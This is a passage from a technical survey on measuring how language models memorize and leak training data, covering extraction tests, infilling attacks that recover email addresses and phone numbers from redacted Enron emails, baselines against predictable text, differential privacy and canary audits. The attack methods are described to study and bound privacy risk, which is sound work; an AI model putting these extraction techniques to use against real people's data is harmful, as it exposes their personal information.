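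Some developers publish results from such tests. For the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google prompted its models with 50 tokens from each of a large sample of training texts and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the original text. It counted exact matches and approximate ones, in which up to 10 percent of the text could differ. Both kinds of match were less common than with earlier Gemma and Gemini models, and approximate matches were roughly 24 times as common as exact ones.

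Google's detection software found no personal information in the outputs that matched a training text for the full 50 tokens. It did not check outputs with shorter matches, so this result does not show whether an attacker could extract a phone number alone.

*Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open Swiss models, gave the attacker far more text. It placed passages from old books in the training data up to 128 times and later prompted the models with as many as 5,000 tokens from them. The continuations overlapped with the originals no more than with unrelated books. These overlap scores are not directly comparable with Google's match rates. Shared software may make results more uniform. The auditing library *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes both the pass-or-fail test and the probabilistic one, with 50 tokens for each part.

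### A redacted document

An attacker may also have the text that comes after the secret, for example if a court releases documents with names and addresses blacked out. Most language models write from left to right and cannot use later text directly. Diffusion language models start with gaps and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the (n, p) definition to diffusion models.

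In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, on 10,000 Enron emails. They then gave the model different parts of 100-token passages and measured how many of the hidden email addresses it filled in correctly.

| Text the attacker has | Email addresses recovered |
|---|---|
| First 50 tokens | 2.0% |
| Last 50 tokens | 2.2% |
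| First 25 and last 25 tokens | 6.3% |
| Everything up to the address | 16.3% |
| Everything except the address | 40.5% |

Fifty tokens of context were about three times as useful when they came from both ends of the passage rather than one. The rates at the bottom of the table are much higher partly because an attacker with a redacted copy needs only the address. When half of the passage is hidden, the address can be anywhere in that half, and the model may have to reconstruct other text around it.

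Before fine-tuning, the model filled in 1.4 percent of the addresses from the same redacted text. If this is a fair estimate of the baseline, the attacker's advantage is about 39 percentage points. For phone numbers, fine-tuning raised the rate from 0.3 to 28.9 percent. The test may overstate how much an attacker could recover from a real redacted document, because the attacker shows the model how long the secret is by placing one gap marker for each missing token. A black bar or the word "redacted" reveals less about the secret's length.

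Wang and Asokan also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an ordinary left-to-right model, on the same emails. Given all the text before an address, it recovered 35.9 percent of the addresses, more than twice as many as the diffusion model. They then used a method from Lukas and colleagues that lets a left-to-right model use later text too. The model generates 16 candidates for the gap, and the attacker keeps the one that makes the whole passage most probable. This raised the rate to 49.9 percent. With text on both sides of the gap, the ordinary model still leaked more addresses than the diffusion model, but the difference was much smaller than in the usual test.

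### A list of candidates

An attacker with a list of candidates can look for the secret by comparing the probabilities the model gives them, even if the model never writes the secret. Researchers use this approach with canaries, artificial secrets whose possible values they know.

This test also has the clearest prior. A 40 percent success rate would be worse than guessing if there were two equally likely candidates, and would show severe leakage if there were 10,000.

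Some answers are probable for everyone, so the most probable candidate is not always the best guess. Furukawa and Oprea found that the original model produced New York or Los Angeles for nearly every user. They therefore rank cities and dates of birth by how much more probable they are after a prompt about the target than after a general one, such as "The date of birth is".

Suppose a model gives New York a probability of 0.06 after the general prompt and 0.05 after the target's name, and gives Tulsa 0.001 and 0.004. New York is more probable in both cases, but Tulsa is four times as probable after the name as after the general prompt. This ratio resembles the posterior-to-prior ratio in the census audit, except that both probabilities are the model's rather than the attacker's.

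### The prompt as knowledge and as query

In the census audit, the landlord's knowledge has no effect on what the Census Bureau publishes. Two landlords who know different things about a block see the same noisy count and interpret it differently. With a language model, what the attacker knows can change the output itself. Let K be the attacker's knowledge, s the prompt and y the model's reply. For a fact that is either true or false,

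posterior odds = prior odds given K × Pr(y | fact true, s, K) / Pr(y | fact false, s, K)

K determines the prior odds, as it does for the landlord. It also determines which prompts the attacker can write, and different prompts produce different replies.

If the 50 tokens before a phone number reveal its area code, only seven of the ten digits remain unknown, and someone guessing without the model is a thousand times as likely to be right. Those tokens also recreate the number's context in the training data, which may make the model much more likely to produce it. The success rate alone does not show how much each effect contributed.

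Some experiments partly separate the two. Makhlouf and colleagues' blank header and leading sentence require almost the same knowledge, so the difference between 374 and 114 addresses comes mainly from the query. Wang and Asokan, like Furukawa and Oprea, send the same prompts to a model before and after fine-tuning, which shows what the training data added. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compares the probability of a continuation after the usual prompt with its probability after a prompt that adds surrounding text.

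Another approach is to discount what the attacker already had. In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prompted Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, with short pieces of DNA from viruses and plasmids (small rings of DNA found mostly in bacteria). The attacker had a collection of such sequences but not the ones to be recovered. In 22 cases, the model produced a long stretch that matched a single training record.

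Related organisms share much of their DNA, so a match might only repeat a sequence the attacker already has. When Mao and colleagues excluded matches that were at least 99 percent identical to a sequence in the attacker's collection, 11 of the 22 cases remained. Only four remained when they lowered the threshold to 98 percent.

Published model weights are also a fixed release, and attackers can run any prompt they like on their own copies. Kazan and Reiter could take a single released count and calculate the posterior for a landlord with any prior. Researchers have no such formula for language models, so to find out what a better-informed chatbot user would learn, they have to write a new prompt and run the model again.

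## Telling memorization from predictable text

A language model can produce the right text without having memorized it. In an extreme demonstration, Cooper and colleagues gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, the openings of Wikipedia articles and told it to repeat them word for word. It reproduced 70.1 percent of the openings in its training data and 70.6 percent of those published after its training data ended. The nearly equal rates show that the model was copying its prompt. Without the second rate, the first could be mistaken for evidence of massive leakage.

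More serious tests can have the same problem. One published method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a given text, and counts the text as memorized if the prompt is shorter. Cooper and colleagues tested Llama 2 13B with a slightly relaxed success rule and found such a prompt for a famous Wayne Gretzky quotation. They also found one for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

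To tell memorization from predictable text, researchers compare a model's output with an estimate of how predictable the text was. This estimate serves a similar purpose to the attacker's prior in the census audit, but most estimates now in use differ from a prior in ways that matter for privacy.

### Comparison with texts the model never saw

Cooper and colleagues use matched non-members, passages outside the training data, as their baseline. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated January 2021 to December 2023, all in OLMo 2's training data, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the base model the first 50 tokens of each passage and scored it on the continuation.

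To test one passage, they rank its score among the scores of the N controls:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If the passage was absent from the training data and otherwise resembles the controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Its chance of scoring higher than all but K − 1 of the N controls is at most K/(N + 1). With 5,000 controls and a false-positive limit of 0.1 percent, the largest K that meets the limit is 5, so a passage counts as memorized only if it scores higher than the fifth-highest control. Statisticians call this kind of rank-based method a conformal test.

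The limit holds on average over possible sets of controls. For 95 percent of such sets, the true false-positive rate would be between 0.03 and 0.20 percent.

The simplest version scores each passage with the usual pass-or-fail extraction test, so the false-positive level depends on how many controls the model completes exactly.

| Length of continuation | Training passages reproduced | Certified false-positive level | Level as a share of the training rate |
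|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

Predictable text therefore accounts for about a quarter of the apparent extraction at 10 tokens, although the comparison can't show which passages those are. At 50 tokens, it accounts for almost none. The 0.04 percent comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

The false-positive level is the probability of passing the test if the text was absent, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio, not the prior. An exact 10-token match is about 4.1 times as common for training passages as for controls (7.54/1.84), and an exact 50-token match is about 18 times as common. Someone who gave a Wikipedia passage a 1 percent chance of being in the training data would raise that to about 4 percent after a 10-token match, or 16 percent after a 50-token match. If they started with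 a 50 percent chance, the posteriors would be 80 and 95 percent. These probabilities are about whether a passage was in the training data, and someone looking for a phone number would instead need a prior over the possible numbers.

A more sensitive version of the test uses the probability of the continuation as the score. Keeping false positives to 0.1 percent requires a threshold of 0.95 for 10-token continuations but only 0.0000089 for 50-token ones, because the model hardly ever assigns an unseen 50-token passage even that much probability. After subtracting the false-positive level, Cooper and colleagues find memorization in 1.06 percent of the 10-token cases and 2.64 percent of the 50-token cases, even though the model reproduces the longer continuations less often.

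Good controls are hard to find. Controls that contain text the model has already seen can hide memorization. Twelve of the 5,000 control passages from 2024 contained older text that the model could have seen, and removing them raised the measured memorization rate at the strictest possible threshold from 0.44 to 3.06 percent. Controls that are less predictable than the tested texts set the threshold too low and so overstate memorization.

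Predictability depends on content as well as length, so the first row of the table does not by itself cast doubt on most evidence that models leak personal details, even though many of those details are about ten tokens long or shorter. Proper controls for phone numbers would be other phone numbers, which are harder to guess than prose and would probably set a much lower threshold.

### Memorized text that is out of reach

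A sample of passages can't show how much of a particular document a model has memorized, so Cooper and colleagues tested whole books on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They paired each of four books from its training data with a book the same author published after the training cutoff. They then slid a window along each book, using 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the continuation.

The threshold for each pair is the highest probability that the model assigns to any continuation in the newer book. Before setting the threshold, the researchers removed quotations from older works, such as those from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which Suzanne Collins repeatedly quotes in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*. Neighbouring windows share most of their text, so they are not an independent sample and the threshold has no associated false-positive rate.

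| Book in the training data | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share above 100,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |

In the fourth book, Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*, only one window exceeded its threshold, so training on a book does not by itself make a model memorize it.

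The thresholds are small because they multiply the probabilities of many tokens. A probability of 10⁻²¹ for 50 tokens corresponds to an average of about 0.38 per token. The model often reaches that average over a few tokens of unfamiliar prose, but it never did over 50 tokens in a row in Dan Brown's newer novel.

However, nobody could extract such a passage by repeated sampling. A 95 percent chance of generating it once would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text extractably memorized only if it passes the comparison with controls and someone could generate it within a realistic number of attempts. With an illustrative limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word, or 18.7 percent if up to five of each passage's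 50 tokens may differ.

A systematic search for probable continuations can take less computation than random sampling. One such search used about as much computation as 20 samples and returned 800 candidates per passage. These included the exact text for 10.4 percent of the book, some of which would have taken more than 100,000 random attempts to find. Someone who didn't know the book would still have to recognise the right candidate among the 800.

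The distinction also has legal consequences. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that copyright law will treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. Courts have only begun to consider the question. A Munich court found in 2025 that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that appeared in its outputs, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of its training images.

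Whether a text is safe depends on the attack. A chatbot user can't recover a secret by asking repeatedly if the model generates it with a probability of only 10⁻²¹. But someone who already has the text and can read the model's probabilities needs only one calculation to see that this probability is suspiciously high for that text, so it may still be exposed to membership inference.

### Completing text that was never in the training data

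*Language models may verbatim complete text they were not explicitly trained on* (Liu et al., 2025) challenged the use of extraction as evidence of what a model was trained on. If a model can complete a text word for word without having seen it, a correct completion doesn't prove that the text was in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues reply that Liu and colleagues did not remove near-duplicates from the texts they counted as unseen. Training on a slightly different copy effectively exposes a model to the text, so completing it may still reflect memorization. They also argue that controls account for general predictability, because whatever makes unseen text easier to complete also raises the threshold.

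The disagreement is partly about whether the unit is a single document or all the documents that contain the same information, and privacy guarantees raise the same question. Suppose someone's phone number appears on ten web pages. If a developer removes one page from the training data and the model still produces the number, that page was not necessary for the leak, but the person has no reason to be reassured. Cooper and colleagues' definition counts this as memorization if the remaining copies are similar enough, which is closer to what the person would care about.

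The reply is weaker for text that a model pieces together from fragments. If many documents each contain a different fifth of a sentence, none of them is a near-duplicate in the usual sense, but together they may make the whole sentence probable. A random sample of controls includes such cases only as often as they occur naturally, so it doesn't protect against a false positive when someone picks a test sentence because its fragments are common.

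### Overlap between the prompt and the secret

Personal details are often predictable because the prompt gives part of them away. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, propose measuring this directly from the text:

overlap = longest run of characters shared by the prompt and the secret / length of the secret

They ignore capitalization, spaces and punctuation. For email addresses, they score the parts before and after the @ sign separately, leave out endings such as ".com", and average the two scores, weighted by length. They argue that recovering a secret is valid evidence of memorization only when the overlap is low.

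The prompt "The email of Maria Lopez is" contains most of the invented address maria.lopez@gmail.com. All ten letters of "marialopez" are in the prompt, and so are four of the five letters of "gmail", because "email" contains "mail". The overlap is 14/15, or 0.93.

Luo and colleagues collected names, email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages from the public training data of three multilingual models. They prompted the models with the 100 tokens before each address or number. The table gives the results for the largest, mGPT, which has 13 billion parameters.

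| Detail | Recovered | Average overlap when recovered | Average overlap when not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 527 (1.08%) | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 118 (0.23%) | 0.85 | 0.18 |

When Luo and colleagues counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, recovery fell to nearly zero in every language. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits. In another test, the prompt gave a person's name, sometimes with their phone number, instead of the preceding text. About 80 percent of the email addresses recovered this way were Gmail addresses, mostly in an obvious format such as first name and surname.

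Their best evidence that the models were guessing comes from 16,826 cases outside the training data. At each level of overlap, the models recovered details from these cases about as often as details they had trained on. Like Cooper and colleagues, they make a comparison with non-members, which supports the conclusion better than the overlap score alone.

The largest model still recovered a few items with low overlap: an English-language phone number (0.20), a Swedish phone number (0.33), and a Belarusian email address (0). These are the most likely cases of real memorization in the experiment, because the prompts revealed so little about the answers.

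The models also produced real details when the prompt named nobody. When asked only for phone numbers, the largest model generated 2,074 real ones, about 0.3 percent of the numbers it produced. Overlap can't explain these matches, but chance might. Testing that would require generating random numbers in the same formats and counting how many are real.

Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier work substantially overestimated the risk to privacy. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested, which have 560 million to 13 billion parameters and are small and old by 2026 standards. An additional test used GPT-J-6B, from 2021. Luo and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, which greatly increased recovery in Wang and Asokan's experiment with redacted emails. The prompts were the same with and without fine-tuning, so overlap can't account for the increase.

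Overlap is also a poor substitute for a prior, because it measures shared characters, not probability. Thousands of people may be called Maria Lopez, but at most one of them owns maria.lopez@gmail.com. An attacker with a particular Maria Lopez in mind should give that address a low prior, despite the overlap of 0.93. For someone with a very rare name, an address in the same format would have the same overlap but a much higher prior. Conversely, a prompt that mentions Broadway and Wall Street has little overlap with "New York" but makes it easy to guess.

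### How common a continuation is

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) use a baseline that is a probability. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, they compare how probable a continuation is after its own prefix with how probable it is in general:

ratio = P(suffix | prefix) / P(suffix)

To estimate the denominator, they give the model 5,000 random passages from its training data and average the probability of the suffix after each one. A text counts as memorized if the numerator and the ratio both exceed set thresholds. In their example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" simply because the name is a common placeholder. The numerator and denominator would then both be high.

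Like the ratio that Furukawa and Oprea used to rank cities and dates of birth, this has the form of a posterior-to-prior ratio.

Tiwari and colleagues applied the test to the largest models in two older families, OPT and Llama. Of the texts that an ordinary extraction test would have classified as memorized, 55 to 90 percent failed this one. The failure rate was highest for names of people, places and organisations, many of them famous. Even in a set of texts that each occur only once in the training data, about 40 percent failed.

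The share that passed generally fell as models grew, which Tiwari and colleagues take as a sign that larger models rely more on general patterns. But larger models can still memorize more. Using matched controls and 50-token continuations, Cooper and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 had memorized 2.74 percent of passages and the 32-billion-parameter version 3.70 percent.

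All these shares depend on the threshold for the ratio. Tiwari and colleagues set it to the average ratio for a collection of easily predicted texts, and they note that this does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate.

The denominator also represents an attacker who knows nothing about the context. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and 0.0001 after a random passage. The ratio is 9,000, even though the model could have learned the fact from any of thousands of documents. The metric filters out continuations that are common everywhere, but it can fail to filter out those that are predictable only from their prefix.

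#### Models trained with and without the text

Counterfactual memorization, which Zhang and colleagues defined in 2023, deals with both kinds of predictability. It compares models trained with a text x against models trained without it:

memorization of x = average score on x when x was in the training data − average score on x when it was not

A model that never saw a particular sentence about Paris would still complete it correctly, so training on that sentence would make almost no difference. Jarmin and colleagues defended the same kind of counterfactual comparison for the census.

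Measuring counterfactual memorization takes a lot of computation because each text needs its own retrained models. Tiwari and colleagues could measure it only on a small scale. They trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on Wikipedia text, chose 50 prefix and suffix pairs, and retrained without each pair in turn. The logarithm of their ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization across the 50 pairs.

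A correlation of 0.71 is moderate support, since it means that one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Some correlation was also expected because both measures start from the log probability that the full model assigns to the suffix and differ only in what they subtract. Tiwari and colleagues recommend their metric for ranking texts, not as a replacement for the counterfactual measure, and say that it places no limit on what an adaptive attacker could extract.

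### A phone number with two digits missing

These measures can disagree. Suppose an attacker knows the first eight digits of someone's ten-digit phone number and puts them in the prompt. The attacker considers all 100 possible endings equally likely, so their prior for the right one is 1/100. The model completes the number correctly 40 percent of the time.

The overlap is 0.8, so a filter with a limit of 0.5 discards the case, even though the model raised the attacker's chance of getting the number right from 1 to 40 percent. The 1 percent already accounts for the eight digits the attacker knew, so they don't reduce what the model adds.

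Whether this is memorization depends on how well the model predicts numbers it hasn't seen. In one version, the model gives the correct ending of an unseen number a probability of only 0.01, so it must have learned the number in the example from its training data. In another version, the number belongs to an office switchboard and ends in 00. The model has learned that switchboard numbers often end this way, and it gives 00 a probability of 0.40 for offices it has never seen. In both versions, we assume these two digits have a probability of 1 in 10,000 after a random passage.

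| Measure | Memorized number | Switchboard number |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the prompt | 0.8 (discarded) | 0.8 (discarded) |
| Probability of the right ending for comparable unseen numbers | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Prior-aware ratio | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Probability with the number in the training data, divided by the probability without it | 40 | 1 |
| Gain of an attacker who thinks all endings equally likely | 40 | 40 |

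Only the comparisons with unseen numbers and with a model trained without this number distinguish the two versions. The attacker in the table gains the same amount in both. In the switchboard version, that gain comes from a general fact, as it did for the insurer who learned from a survey that smokers often have lung disease. An attacker who already knew how offices choose their numbers would have started at 40 percent and gained nothing.

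Detecting memorization and measuring an attacker's gain are therefore different tasks, but they can share a baseline: the chance that the same prompt would produce the right answer if the person's text had not been in the training data. A memorization test checks whether the model's probability is too far above that baseline to be a coincidence. For an attacker who can predict as well as a model trained without the text, the baseline is also the prior, and the gain is how much the model raises it. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* can pass the memorization test by a factor of 100,000 even though someone sampling from the model has almost no chance of seeing it.

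The remedies also differ. Deleting the person's number from the training data would protect that memorized number but not the switchboard number. Tiwari and colleagues warn that removing data will largely fail when an output comes from a widespread pattern.

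## An extraction experiment with unequal priors on a differentially private model

Unlike the landlord in the census audit, attackers in language-model tests rarely have an explicit prior or know how the noise is distributed. The closest counterpart to the audit is an experiment in a paper by Swanberg and colleagues, first posted in July 2025, which has also appeared as *Beyond the Worst Case*. They used DP-SGD to fine-tune GPT-2 on artificial secrets with known priors, then guessed the secrets by combining the prior with the model's output. They also calculated the most any attacker could gain from each kind of secret.

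### Random numbers, passwords and names

The simplest secret is a random nine-digit number. Each of the billion possible values has the same prior, 10⁻⁹.

People choose nine-digit passwords much less evenly. Swanberg and colleagues assume that password frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which frequency falls as a power of rank, so a few passwords are very common and most are extremely rare. They cite roughly 43 million known uses of 123456789.

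For names in the Enron emails, the prior depends on the surrounding text, and no table of these probabilities exists. Swanberg and colleagues estimated them using GPT-2 before fine-tuning. They sampled 500 passages, collected the names from them, and measured how unlikely each name was in each passage under the model. They then rescaled these scores into probabilities. The resulting prior represents an attacker with as much information about Enron as GPT-2 contains, though a colleague of the sender could often guess better.

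### How small epsilon must be for each secret

Swanberg and colleagues measure risk by scaled advantage, which is the share of the distance from the prior to certainty that the attacker gains. Their limit for a single target can be rewritten in these terms. Ignoring δ, which is only 10⁻⁵ in the experiment,

scaled advantage ≤ x / (1 + x), where x = prior × (e^ε − 1)

To keep the scaled advantage to 0.05, ε can therefore be at most

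ε = log(1 + 1/(19 × prior))

The paper reports the following values of ε for the most probable secret of each kind. The priors for names and passwords come from solving the formula for the prior.

| Secret | Prior of the most probable value | Largest ε for a scaled advantage of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 10⁻⁹ | 17.8 |
| Name in an Enron email | about 0.0054 | 2.37 |
| Nine-digit password | about 0.185 | 0.25 |

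A model trained with ε = 10 would protect the random number well, but the limit on scaled advantage would be close to 1 for the most probable name and password.

People with the same kind of secret can also face very different risks. At ε = 1, the limit is 0.24 for the most common password and far below 0.05 for the median one.

The figure for passwords depends heavily on the assumed distribution. A prior of 0.185 means that nearly one in five people with a nine-digit password chose the same one. In the simplest form of Zipf's law, the second most common value is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. Under that law, the most common of a billion possible passwords would have a prior of about 0.047, and ε could be 0.75 instead of 0.25.

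All these ε values are for replacing one record with another. For an add/remove guarantee, a developer would generally have to halve them, which gives about 0.12 for the most common password.

### Larger advantages and smaller ratios

The most common password has the highest limit on advantage but the lowest limit on the posterior-to-prior ratio. The table shows both limits for the same three secrets at ε = 1.

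| Secret | Prior | Highest posterior | Posterior-to-prior ratio | Scaled advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.72 | nearly 0 |
| Most probable name | 0.0054 | 0.015 | 2.69 | 0.009 |
| Commonest password | 0.185 | 0.38 | 2.06 | 0.24 |

In all three cases the likelihood ratio can be at most e, or about 2.72. The random number's probability rises by almost that factor but remains tiny. The password's probability only doubles, because the ratio multiplies the odds rather than the probability, but its prior is so high that doubling adds almost 20 percentage points.

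The census audit has the same pattern. A landlord with a prior of 1/2 had a lower average posterior-to-prior ratio than one with a prior of 1/864 (1.05 against 1.22), but a larger average increase in probability (2.4 percentage points against 0.03).

Scaled advantage has its own drawback when priors are high. At ε = 1, an attacker who is already 95 percent sure of a secret can reach at most 98.1 percent. The gain is only 3 percentage points, but the scaled advantage is 0.62 because the gain removes most of the attacker's remaining doubt. By this measure, the attacker is a greater threat than one whose chance of guessing the most common password doubles. Simple advantage, which is posterior minus prior, would reverse that ranking.

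### The attack on GPT-2

For the attack, Swanberg and colleagues simplified each distribution to ten possible values, represented by new tokens added to GPT-2's vocabulary. Each canary consisted of an identifying token followed by one of ten secret tokens reserved for that canary. The secrets imitated the uneven distributions of passwords and names, but GPT-2 did not train on any actual passwords or names in this test.

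They fine-tuned the model on 100 canaries with DP-SGD, tuning the clipping length, learning rate and number of passes through the data at each privacy level. The attacker has the finished model, the prior and the identifying token of each canary. For each canary, the attacker combines the model's probabilities for the ten candidates with the prior and guesses the candidate with the highest result.

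Suppose one candidate has a prior of 0.50 and another has a prior of 0.05, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.08 and 0.30. An attacker who multiplies each prior by the model's probability gets 0.040 and 0.015, and so guesses the first candidate. If the second is correct, the attack fails even though the model has learned something about the secret.

The landlord instead multiplies the prior by the probability of the published count. The equivalent for GPT-2 would be the probability that training would produce this exact model if the secret had a given value. Nobody can calculate that for a real language model, so the attacker uses the probability the model assigns to the secret.

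The reduction to ten values also prevents the attack from testing the figure of 17.8 for random numbers. A uniform secret in the attack has a prior of 1/10 instead of one in a billion, so the same formula gives a required ε of 0.42.

The attacker also knows the exact probability distribution of the secrets. Swanberg and colleagues note that real attackers rarely know this, and they leave the effect of an approximate prior to future work.

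### An ideal attack for comparison

An attack may fall short of a theoretical limit because the limit is too high or because the attack is weak. To distinguish between these explanations, Swanberg and colleagues added an idealised version of the problem in which they could calculate the best possible attack.

In this version, each secret is a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the position of the true value and 0 everywhere else. A program adds Gaussian noise with variance σ² to each number and publishes the results. If aᵢ and aⱼ are the published numbers for two candidates, then

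likelihood ratio = exp((aᵢ − aⱼ)/σ²)

A landlord comparing two cells of the noisy census histogram uses the same formula, with ρ in place of 1/σ², so the ideal attack is the census calculation applied to ten cells instead of two.

For example, suppose one candidate is five times as probable as another before the attacker sees the published numbers, which are 0.2 for the first and 1.5 for the second. With σ = 1, the likelihood ratio in favour of the second is exp(1.3), or about 3.7. This is less than 5, so the attacker still guesses the first. With σ = 0.8, the ratio is about 7.6, so the attacker guesses the second.

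*Ball Differential Privacy* describes a similar attack on a model released with Gaussian noise added directly to its parameters. The attacker trains the model once with each candidate record, measures how far the resulting parameters are from the released ones, and adjusts for each candidate's prior probability. DP-SGD instead adds noise at every training step, and each step affects the next, so a simple distance comparison on the final model doesn't work.

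#### Between the limit and the ideal attack

The theoretical limit almost exactly matches the ideal attack's success when secrets are uniformly distributed, but is higher than the attack can reach when they are passwords or names.

One reason is that this version of the limit uses the prior of the attacker's best guess before seeing the output. If the output leads the attacker to guess a rarer value, the chance of being right is below the limit. The proof that a closely related limit is exact for randomized response requires that no value be more than e^ε times as probable as another. At ε = 1, that ratio is about 2.7. The simplest form of Zipf's law breaks this condition because the most common value is three times as probable as the third most common.

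Developers who rely on this limit may therefore add more noise than they need when some secrets are much more common than others. Swanberg and colleagues suggest that a limit specific to Gaussian noise might be tighter, but it would apply to fewer methods.

#### Between the ideal attack and the actual one

The attack on GPT-2 performed nearly as well as the ideal attack at ε = 1 and ε = 100, but much worse than it at ε = 10, especially for unequal priors. The close match at ε = 1 and ε = 100 is weak evidence of the attack's quality, since there is almost nothing to find at the lower value and very little noise at the higher one.

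Swanberg and colleagues think the likely cause is that the attacker sees only the finished model. That model may no longer retain a secret it learned early in training. The ideal attack corresponds to an attacker who sees the model after every training step and whose candidates affect it in completely separate ways.

The failure of the actual attack therefore does not prove that ε = 10 is safe. Someone might find a better attack or obtain intermediate versions of the model. But a developer who publishes only the final model may be leaking less than the ideal attack suggests. Nobody has proved which is the case.

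Swanberg and colleagues found a similar gap with data much closer to a census. They fitted a statistical model to records from the American Community Survey, generated 100 new records from it so that they knew the exact prior, and published noisy counts for combinations of three characteristics. The attacker knew all but one characteristic of each record. At ε = 1, the attack guessed sex correctly in 65 records, compared with 56 using the prior alone. The theoretical limit, at 95 percent confidence, was 84. At ε = 3, an attacker who had to infer more than five characteristics at once did no better than with the prior alone.

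### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced the random-number test for language models. They inserted sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" into the training data and ranked all billion possible numbers by the probability the trained model gave them. They called the result exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

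With a billion possible numbers, the maximum exposure is 29.9. If the true number ranks thousandth, its exposure is 19.9, and an attacker who tries the numbers in rank order will find it on the thousandth attempt. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of attempts.

Carlini and colleagues also trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees and extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they examined.

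Their results with DP-SGD were reassuring. A small model trained on financial news without DP had an estimated exposure of 31.0, and they could extract the canary. (The estimate comes from a fitted curve, so it can exceed the true maximum.) With DP-SGD, exposure was 1.8 at ε = 5.26 and only 2.8 at an ε of one billion. They could not extract the canary in either case.

An ε of one billion guarantees essentially nothing, even for a secret with a billion possible values. The protection in that experiment must have come from how clipping and a little noise affected this particular attack. Random numbers are also the easiest of the three secrets to protect, so the result does not apply to common passwords.

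Exposure is calculated as if every secret were equally likely beforehand, so it can be misleading when priors are unequal. A model might rank 123456789 first among all nine-digit passwords because the password is famous. A person who used it would then have the maximum exposure, even if the model had not been trained on that person's data.

Researchers still use exposure, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) warns that it is not the probability of recovering a secret. A model may rank a secret first among the candidates and still not generate it, so the study measures recovery separately.

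*Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) addresses the problem of unequal priors more directly. With each extraction result, it reports how surprising the secret was to the original model and how often a fixed guessing method recovered such secrets from the prior alone. This recovery rate is a lower bound on the attacker's baseline.

### Testing a claimed epsilon

Researchers also use canaries to check whether training provides the privacy a developer claims, which is usually what "privacy auditing" means in machine learning. The mathematical proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the audit gives a lower limit. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, either the proof or the software contains a mistake.

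Early audits had to train a model hundreds of times. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, needed only one run. They toss a coin for each of many canaries to decide whether to include it, train the model, and guess which canaries it saw. They can skip the doubtful cases. Under pure DP, each guess is right with a probability of at most

e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

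At ε = 1 this is 73 percent. If an auditor got 90 out of 100 guesses right, the claim that ε = 1 would be very hard to believe, since the chance of doing so well if it were true would be less than one in 10,000.

This formula is Swanberg and colleagues' limit with the prior set to 1/2, and their proof builds on the same technique. The 1/2 comes from the coin toss, and the auditor chooses it because it makes the test work well. It is not an estimate of what a real attacker knows.

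Steinke and colleagues audited an image classifier with a claimed ε of 4. Even with access to every training step, they could show only that ε was at least 1.8.

#### Canaries that are easier to detect

Audits of language models were weaker still, partly because the canaries were hard to detect. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* that developers who plant random text as canaries will underestimate leakage, because random text isn't necessarily what a model memorizes most easily. They instead made canaries from tokens that appear nowhere else in the training data, an idea Swanberg and colleagues later used.

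Panda and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned without DP. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, they detected 49.6 percent of the new-token canaries, compared with 4.2 percent of canaries that used random tokens from the existing vocabulary.

They then audited GPT-2 models trained with a claimed ε of 4, using only the finished models' probabilities. The table gives the average lower limits on ε, at 95 percent confidence, from four combinations of dataset and training method.

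| Canary | Lower limit on ε |
|---|---|
| New tokens | 0.97 |
| Unlikely pairs of tokens | 0.54 |
| Rare tokens | 0.49 |
| Random tokens | 0.09 |

In these audits, the model saw each canary about 100 times. When it saw each one only about once, the audit detected nothing. The number of guesses also limits the lower bound an audit can place on ε. With 100 guesses, all of them correct, that bound would be only 2.99 at 99 percent confidence.

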